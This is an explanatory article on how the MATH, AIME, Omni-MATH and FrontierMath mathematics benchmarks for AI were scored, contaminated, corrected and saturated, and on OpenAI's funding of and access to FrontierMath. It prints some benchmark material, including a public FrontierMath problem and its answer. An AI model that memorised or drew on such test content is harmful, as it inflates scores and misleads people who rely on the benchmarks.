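# The saturation of the MATH benchmark and the move to harder mathematics tests for AI

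## Why MATH stopped separating the best models, and the move to AIME and Omni-MATH

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Mathematics problems make good benchmarks because they can require many steps of reasoning and still end in a number that a short program can check. From 2021 until about 2024, the standard mathematical benchmark for language models was MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Once the best models answered nearly all of them correctly, developers and researchers moved to AIME (an American school exam) and Omni-MATH (a collection of olympiad problems), and then to FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level.

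A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart reliably. The ceiling is the highest score achievable in practice, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Contamination is a separate problem, in which test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. It raises scores without raising ability, and it is hard to avoid when the problems come from public competitions, since language models learn from text gathered across the web. Neither problem is evidence of the other, because a model can saturate an exam it has never seen and can score poorly on one it has partly memorised.

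### The MATH dataset

The MATH dataset, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021), contains problems from American school contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, each labelled with a subject, from prealgebra to precalculus, and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The levels follow those of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

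A model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer. This requires a standard form for each answer, so Hendrycks and colleagues set conventions (simplified fractions for probabilities, polynomials in decreasing degree) and had the program treat common variants such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer earns full credit even if the reasoning is bad.

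The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour to work and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. From that trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, far too many to be practical. They concluded that scale alone would not solve MATH and that the field needed new algorithms.

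In one of their experiments, having a model write out a full solution before answering lowered its accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes threw off the steps that followed. Within two years, better models had reversed this result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reached 78.2% on part of the test. They had a model built on GPT-4 write many step-by-step solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, chose which to submit. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 94.8% with a single attempt at each problem. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, also dates the first scores above 90% to 2024. The forecast about scale alone was never cleanly tested,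 because developers changed their methods along with the size of their models.

A "MATH score" may be a score on the full test of 5,000 problems or on one of two common subsets. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training material, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500. They also published the training data, and for models trained on it, only those 500 problems are still a fair test. The other subset is Level 5, the 1,324 hardest test problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, chose it when models had not yet saturated it, partly to avoid running all 5,000 problems. For its headline Level 5 results, Epoch AI replaced the original string comparison with a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. Scores on the full test, MATH-500 and Level 5 are not interchangeable,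 and a lower score on one than on another may have nothing to do with the model.

### OpenAI's switch to AIME

The clearest statement of why developers left MATH is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It says that MATH and GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems, were "no longer effective at differentiating models", so OpenAI evaluated mathematics on the AIME.

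The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour exam with 15 questions. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12. Each answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which suits automatic marking because there are no fractions to simplify and a random guess is right only one time in a thousand. The MAA sets two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, which together provide 30 new problems. The median score is typically four to six out of 15.

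OpenAI's results for the 2024 papers, with its MATH scores for comparison, were as follows.

| Test and sampling method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024, best of 1,000 as ranked by a scoring model | – | – | 93% |

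As OpenAI wanted, the AIME separated its models more than MATH did. The gap between o1 and its early version, o1-preview, was 9.3 points on MATH and almost 30 on the AIME. But the table also shows how much an AIME score depends on the way the tester samples answers. The one-attempt figure, usually written pass@1, is the average share of problems that a model solves in a single try. Taking the most common of 64 answers adds nine points for o1, and picking from 1,000 attempts adds about ten more, with no change to the model. The difference between one company's 93% and another's 74% may therefore come from the number of answers sampled. For GPT-4o, the body of OpenAI's post gives 12%, which matches neither of the two figures in its appendix.

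AIME problems were hardly new material. MATH already contained old ones, as part of level 5, so in moving to the AIME developers stayed with the same family of American contests and dropped the easier questions. That bought difficulty, and the price was a much smaller test. The standard error of a score, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of problems answered correctly and n is the number of problems. At p = 0.9 on the 5,000 problems of the full MATH test, this comes to √(0.09 / 5,000), about 0.4 percentage points. On MATH-500 it is 1.3 points. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME it is √(0.09 / 30), about 5.5 points, and since a rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, a model that scores 90% might have a true success rate anywhere from 79% to the top of the scale.

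The formula treats the problems as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. Running a model on the same 30 questions many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the formula suggests, because both answer the same questions and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this in *MathArena*, which introduced a public leaderboard that tests models on new competitions soon after they take place. By comparing results problem by problem across 143 questions from four competitions, they could distinguish most models from one another, but not the top three, which in May 2025 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

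### How far contamination inflated AIME scores

The 2024 exam papers were on the web within days of the exam, so any later model might have trained on them. To check for this, Balunović and colleagues compared each model's score on AIME 2024 with its score on AIME 2025, which was too recent for most of the models to have seen. Because one year's exam may be easier than the other's, they used the results of human contestants to adjust for difficulty. For example, if a student needed 10 correct answers to be in the top tenth on one exam and 11 on the other, a model that scored 10 on the first should score about 11 on the second. The difference in difficulty would not explain a score well above 11.

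By this standard, most models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024, and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ scored nearly 60 points too high. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT tournament, HMMT, which is less prominent and less likely to appear in training data.

The 60-point case is hard to explain except by contamination. The general excess of 10 to 20 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models were tested on the same two sets of 30 problems. If the 2024 questions happened to suit language models better than they suited teenagers, every model would score above the human line, so the number of models that did would be little evidence of contamination. The HMMT result makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Contamination probably inflated AIME 2024 scores in general, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

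But it did not create the jump that OpenAI reported. Balunović and colleagues measured 81.7% for o1 and 11.7% for GPT-4o on the February 2025 papers, which were set five months after OpenAI's announcement, so neither model could have trained on the questions directly. The gap was as wide as on the 2024 papers. The researchers did find 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, but these were mostly easy and, in their judgement, did not affect the overall results.

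The AIME has new problems every year, which protects it from contamination but not from saturation, because the MAA writes each exam for students of roughly the same standard. In May 2025 the best score on AIME 2025 was 91.7%, by o4-mini, and Balunović and colleagues correctly warned that competitions with numerical answers might saturate as early as 2026. On the final table of Vals AI's *AIME*, dated 16 April 2026 and based on eight runs through the 60 problems of 2024 and 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.1%. Eleven other models were within three points of it, a spread of less than two problems in 60. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. In May 2026 the MathArena team reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026, about 29 problems out of 30, and that the exam was no longer useful for distinguishing frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after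 the February exam, so its score is not protected from contamination as the 2025 figures for o1 were. The MathArena team still considers the AIME useful for testing small models and new research methods.

### Omni-MATH and the problem of the judge

A month after OpenAI's post, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) published *Omni-MATH*, a large, harder replacement for MATH. It has 4,428 problems from competitions ranging from introductory contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most come from official contest pages, and the other 1,186 come from the wiki and forum of Art of Problem Solving. Forum users post their own solutions, so the team kept only the forum problems whose answers agreed and had human annotators check them. In a final sample of 150, they found 97.3% correct. For a model with 90% accuracy, a test of this size has a standard error of under half a percentage point, so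 Omni-MATH avoided the AIME's main statistical weakness.

Each Omni-MATH problem has a difficulty rating between 0 and 10. Gao and colleagues used Art of Problem Solving's ratings for the competitions it covers. For the rest, they showed GPT-4o examples of rated problems and had it estimate the rating. Models did solve fewer of the problems rated as harder. In October 2024, o1-mini, the best model tested, solved 82% of the easiest group, 43% of the hardest, and 60.5% overall. The larger o1-preview scored 52.6%, and GPT-4o scored 30.5%. The researchers limited both o1 models to 4,096 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have lowered their scores because these models work by reasoning at length.

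The team also checked for contamination by giving each model part of a problem and its solution and testing whether it could continue the text word for word. The most any model could continue was 31 problems, or 0.7%. This check detects only memorised wording, so a model trained on a paraphrase, or on the answer alone, would pass it. That is a concern because Omni-MATH consists of old competition problems that had been online for years.

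Omni-MATH was harder to mark than MATH or the AIME. Olympiad answers can be formulas, sets or conditions, and two correct answers may look completely different, so Gao and colleagues used a judge model instead of string comparison. GPT-4o marked the answers for their published scores, and it agreed with human annotators in 98 of 100 sampled cases. Because GPT-4o costs money to run, they also trained a small free model, Omni-Judge, to imitate it. Omni-Judge agreed with the human annotators 86% of the time, which may have seemed good enough in 2024, when the best model got 40% of the problems wrong.

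By January 2026 the leading models were scoring around 85%, and *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) re-examined both the problems and the marking. A mathematician read the whole dataset twice. The team edited 647 problems by repairing broken notation, restoring missing information or adding a tag. They tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for this kind of marking. Of these, 61 depended on an image, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were so defective that they should be removed (some problems have more than one tag).

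Flaws in the tagged problems can cause answers to be graded incorrectly. Some proof questions had an official answer that amounted to "Yes, proven", so a model that supplied an actual proof could be marked wrong. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong. GPT-5 also correctly answered a question that asked for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem of a particular 2023 tournament. This suggests leaked data, because the question can't be solved without the tournament's question papers. If it is effectively impossible to get credit for most of the tagged problems, the highest achievable score on the original Omni-MATH is about five points below 100%.

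Ballon and colleagues then ran five models on the 4,181 remaining problems and had two judges, Omni-Judge and OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers.

| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

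Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.5 points and moved from third place to first when the judge changed. The standard error for a test of this size is about half a point, so chance in the choice of problems cannot explain the shift. A conventional error bar would not have shown that such a shift was possible, because its formula assumes the grading is correct.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was wrong. In 14 cases the dataset was wrong, usually because the official answer was incorrect or incomplete. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. It once rejected a fraction that differed from the official one only in how far it was simplified.

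The 96.4% is the share of disagreements between the two judges in which Omni-Judge was at fault, and they disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers. It doesn't affect the October 2024 scores of 60.5% and 52.6%, which came from GPT-4o's marking. It does undermine the use of Omni-Judge for fine comparisons of strong models. GPT-5's totals under the two judges are just one point apart, but the judges disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Omni-Judge's errors happened to nearly cancel out for GPT-5, but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

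When the best models score 83% to 87% on a test, some of the missing points may be correct answers that the judge rejected or problems that nobody could get right. Models can therefore get similar scores well below 100% because of faulty marking, even when the problems could still separate them. For this reason, Ballon and colleagues argue that saturation is a property of the dataset, model and judge together. Omni-MATH's own judge, Omni-Judge, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro the same score, but better marking of the same answers put them more than five points apart. How much longer Omni-MATH can separate such models depends on the highest achievable score, which is unknown because Ballon and colleagues corrected the questions but did not systematically recheck the official answers. Some of the ten points that Gemini 3 Pro still lacks may therefore be unattainable.

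## How FrontierMath was built, scored, corrected and saturated

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, eight weeks after OpenAI stopped using MATH to compare its models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, with funding from OpenAI, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. Omni-MATH and the AIME, by contrast, rely on contest questions that become public. A typical FrontierMath problem would take a specialist hours or days, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024).

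Each answer is an integer or another exact object, such as a matrix or an algebraic expression, so a short program can check it without a judge model. The problems also had to be "guessproof": someone who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. They then tested six models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with plenty of thinking time and the ability to run code. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

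One of the sample problems that Besiroglu and colleagues made public is about a polynomial p of degree 19. The curve p(x) = p(y) must break into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Every polynomial gives the line x = y, and a typical one gives just one other piece. The polynomial x^19 gives 19 pieces, but they are all lines (over the complex numbers). What works is a Chebyshev polynomial, which has the property

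p(t + 1/t) = t^19 + 1/t^19.

The curve p(x) = p(y) splits into the line x = y and nine ellipses. The problem requires p to be an odd polynomial with real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on x, so that only one answer is possible. The solver submits p(19), which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

The answer is a 25-digit number, which nobody will guess and a program can check instantly. But a solver who happens to think of Chebyshev polynomials can compute it in a few lines of code, without proving that no other polynomial qualifies. That proof is the harder part of the problem and needs a theorem about permutation groups.

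### The tiers and the scoring procedure

The original set had 300 problems in three tiers, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, most Tier 4 authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at launch scored about 5%. Across all attempts, models had solved only three of the problems, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

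Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model receives one question at a time, along with the type of answer expected and a tool for running Python code. Each piece of code may run for 30 seconds, and the tool keeps nothing in memory between calls. The model can work on the problem until it has used 660,000 tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. It must then submit an answer, and the attempt ends at 1,000,000 tokens. The answer is a Python function, `answer()`, that takes no inputs and returns the result. A correct result earns one point and anything else earns zero.

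The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, affects the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the token limit rose tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The same page lists points lost to technical faults, including 21 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 that counted as wrong in one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the connection to the model kept failing.

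### The October 2025 estimate of what was within reach

By October 2025 the best score from a single run on Tiers 1–3 was 29%. A researcher at Epoch AI wanted to know how many more problems current models could solve at least occasionally, on the theory that their successors would solve those reliably. This is measured by pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. In some earlier work, pass@N had grown by a constant amount with every doubling of N. If FrontierMath followed that pattern, models would solve every problem given enough attempts.

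For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems and also analysed 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

| Attempts (N) | GPT-5, pass@N | ChatGPT Agent, pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

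For GPT-5, the first doubling of the number of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. The gain shrank by about a point each time, so the researcher expected the curve to level off below 50%. As a check, GPT-5 made another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and all of them failed. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more tries, but not problems that it could solve very rarely. In the researcher's example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right would need 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

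Adding 95 runs of other models and systems brought the share of problems solved at least once to 57%, or 165 of 290. Epoch AI then guessed that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points, and all the other models about six more, for a limit of 70%. The remaining 30% would be either too hard or faulty. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems at the time, and had estimated an error rate of 7% at the original release. To be cautious, it assumed that 10% were faulty, and concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably out of reach for the models of the day.

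### The 2026 audit

The assumed error rate was far too low. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an independent audit. The audit used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted stage had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid.

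Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, v2, on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI reported correcting 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removing 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. It therefore corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The new version has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve are public, and scores normally cover only the other 326.

Errors in two public problems had been early warnings. The first public sample problem, on a conjecture of Artin's about prime numbers, had a garbled definition that made it meaningless as written. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out in early 2025 that the problem had been online for four months before anyone reported the error. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected another public problem after discovering that several models had correctly answered the question as printed,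 which differed from the one its author had intended.

A reviewer with a few hours for a problem that takes days to solve can check whether the solution looks plausible, but can hardly redo it. Language models can attempt every problem many times, but they are most likely to expose an error when their answer differs from the official one. If a model makes the same mistake as the official answer, the problem may pass. Such an audit therefore tends to find errors that lower models' scores and miss errors that raise them. Human review guards against adopting a model's wrong answer, but does much less to catch errors in problems that no model flagged.

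Given the audit's findings, the October 2025 estimate probably understated what the models could do, although their scores did level off. Of the 290 private problems, 125 remained unsolved by any model, and the audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. These need not be mostly the same problems, since a model can still get the official answer to a badly worded question. But when the official answer is wrong, more attempts do not help. The ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times may have been too hard for it, or some of them may have had wrong official answers, and pass@N cannot distinguish between these explanations.

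Later scores can't show whether the estimate was right, because it was about the models of October 2025. A fair test would require repeating the 32 GPT-5 runs on the corrected problems. Epoch AI had also projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a best v1 score of 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored well above 70%, but on v2.

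### Why v1 and v2 scores do not belong on one trend line

The corrections alone could have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 score from 38% to at most 73%, assuming its answers to the unchanged problems stayed the same. On v1 it solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it had failed all seven of the problems that were later removed, and all 12 corrected ones went from wrong to right, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 41.

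GPT-5.5's actual gain seems to have been about that large. Its Tier 4 score reportedly rose from about 35% on v1 to 73% on v2. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch AI's v2 figure as about 75%. By the same arithmetic, corrections could lift a model from 35% to at most 71%, so a few points of the rise probably come from variation between runs or different settings. A chart that joined the two versions would make this doubling look like progress between models.

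The Decoder also contrasted Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, without saying which version of FrontierMath the older score came from. Epoch AI has since run some earlier models on v2 so that their scores can be compared with those of newer models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. So v1 ranked the models roughly correctly, even though its percentages were much too low.

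### The saturation of Tier 4

Before the audit, the Tier 4 record had been rising every few months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the record GPT-5 Pro set in autumn 2025, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the one GPT-5.2 Pro set in January 2026. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's scores for v2. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that saturated Tier 4, gives the most recent figures.

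| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | v2 | about 75% | Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 88% | Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | v2 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
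| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | v2 | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 97.6% | OpenAI |

In June, Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On v1, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 12 points higher on Tiers 1–3 than on Tier 4. The tiers rank problems by how hard they are for people, but that ranking made no visible difference to Fable 5's scores.

Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) and Fable 5.1 solved 36 (87.8%), so the ten-point gap is four problems. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable 5.1 solved plus four more, a standard test would give two equally good models about a one-in-eight chance of a result this lopsided. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across its effort settings, which tends to raise scores slightly. For Fable 5, henry reports 90.2% and OpenAI reports 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

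Epoch AI also counts the problems that any model has solved in any run. On v1, models had solved 9 of the 48 private problems in autumn 2025, 17 in January 2026 and 20 after GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, as henry reported, Astra solved the last unsolved problem, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. OpenAI quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calling it the "end of one era, start of another". Saturation in this sense does not require any model to score 100% in a single run, and Astra did not.

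At the end of that month OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which reportedly scored 100% on Tier 4. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) places it one point below Astra on a general index of ability. If the 100% is right, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Astra on Tier 4 by one problem.

### Did the models solve the problems as intended?

Like MATH, FrontierMath marks only the final answer. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose author won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, argued that this made the scores hard to interpret. The author had helped select contest problems with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly difficult to make them creative. By OpenAI's measurement, its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, but as far as the author knew, it could not solve any problems from recent olympiads, which require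 proofs. In the author's own trials, mostly on problems from a Hungarian high school competition, the model did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade. Comparing these results with OpenAI's was not quite fair, because OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than ordinary users could. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath nevertheless agreed with the general point, and added that some of the problems were much easier to guess than others.

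Some Tier 4 authors later saw models take shortcuts. According to Epoch AI, Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved one of his problems validly, but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI also reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved another author's problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding the preprint is a legitimate research skill, but not the skill the problem was written to test. Shortcuts can also lead to wrong answers. One author thought that models kept failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

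Other authors were more impressed. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. The second solution is better evidence than a favourable review, since a trick that fits one version of a question is less likely to work on the next. The number theorist Ken Ono generally approved of the solution to his problem but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. The last unsolved problem was one of Pantone's. According to henry, Pantone said Astra's solution was quite close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

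These comments cover only a few of the problems, so the share of Tier 4 answers that came from shortcuts is unknown, though it was probably higher for the models of 2025 than for Astra. The wider complaint that models good at numerical answers cannot write proofs is out of date. Astra helped find a proof, published by OpenAI, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the best earlier bound of 240. But a near-perfect score on questions with known numerical answers is a poor guide to how often a model can prove something new. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra scored 3% on a test of unsolved problems that accepts only computer-checked proofs.

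## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and could read both the questions and the solutions. Readers knew that the problems were unpublished, and many assumed that no AI developer had seen them.

### How the arrangement became public

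The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the November announcement and received it before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its new reasoning model, o3.

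OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. On the same day, Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper, the first to include thanks to OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

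The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that a separate held-out set (problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have) would let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing that set. Epoch AI published its fuller clarification later that month.

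OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to all the statements and solutions except for a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it may not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI also promised verbally not to train its models on the problems.

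### What contributors knew

The contributing mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems, and the LessWrong post said that Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in shared online editors. According to the post, most of them believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. Some might have refused to take part had they known more. A hard private test helps a developer measure its own progress, and a mathematician who wanted to help the public follow AI might not have wanted to help OpenAI build it.

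Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. According to a later clarification, the contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI had told some of them this without naming the company. The contract therefore explains why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them didn't know that an AI company was involved. Epoch AI accepted the blame for not telling them, and Besiroglu added that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors everything.

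### Unequal access among developers

OpenAI could run FrontierMath on its own models whenever it liked and examine each failure. Its competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test their models, and they received a score. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets advance copies of the exam and pays for help with the answers.

Epoch AI replied that clients normally own the work they commission, that a benchmark of this size is expensive, and that it remained free to evaluate models from any developer. This is a fair defence of the funding, but it does not make developers' access to the problems equal. Epoch AI has taken care to keep the problems from other developers. For example, when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks, for data security.

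Romer also objected to the planned held-out set. He argued that if OpenAI had the 50 problem statements, it could hire mathematicians to solve them, perhaps the same ones who had written them. He is right that withholding only the solutions is a weak safeguard. It would catch a model that had memorised the official answers, but not a company determined to cheat. Romer's prediction that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3 was at least partly wrong, because Epoch AI tested the released model three months later.

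### How access could raise scores without training on the problems

The promise not to train on FrontierMath did not rule out using it to make decisions during development. The simplest case is a choice between several versions of a model. Suppose a developer has ten versions that would each solve 20% of problems like these in the long run. On a test of 180 problems, the standard error is

√( 0.2 × 0.8 / 180 ) ≈ 3 percentage points.

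The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. A developer who reports the top version's score will therefore report nearly 25%, although no version's true rate is above 20%. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Choosing between finished versions can add a few points to a score, but it can't raise it from 2% to 25%.

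Repeated use earlier in development is harder to put a limit on. Researchers testing training methods on small models could keep whichever methods raise the FrontierMath score, and repeat this hundreds of times. They could also use the written solutions to check a second model that grades individual steps of reasoning. Some of the resulting improvement would be real mathematical ability and some would be a fit to the kind of problem Epoch AI tends to set, and researchers could not tell from the score how much each contributed.

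One answer to this worry is that OpenAI could easily have paid for another set of hard problems and used that instead. I think this is a good reply to the claim that FrontierMath gave OpenAI's research a large boost, but not to the claim about scores, because a different set would not have steered OpenAI's models towards FrontierMath in particular.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If so, neither training on the problems nor selecting a version that did well on them can have inflated o3's score of 25.2%. His account is more plausible because only six weeks passed between the benchmark's publication and o3's announcement, although OpenAI may have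 had some of the problems earlier. But outsiders cannot check the account, and it does not cover any later model.

Critics were reluctant to take OpenAI's word. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus asking whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly, including on new problems generated from it. Glazer believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Romer thought the point about incentives was naive, arguing that in a race to dominate a market, a false claim only has to survive until the company has won.

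### Epoch AI's test of o3

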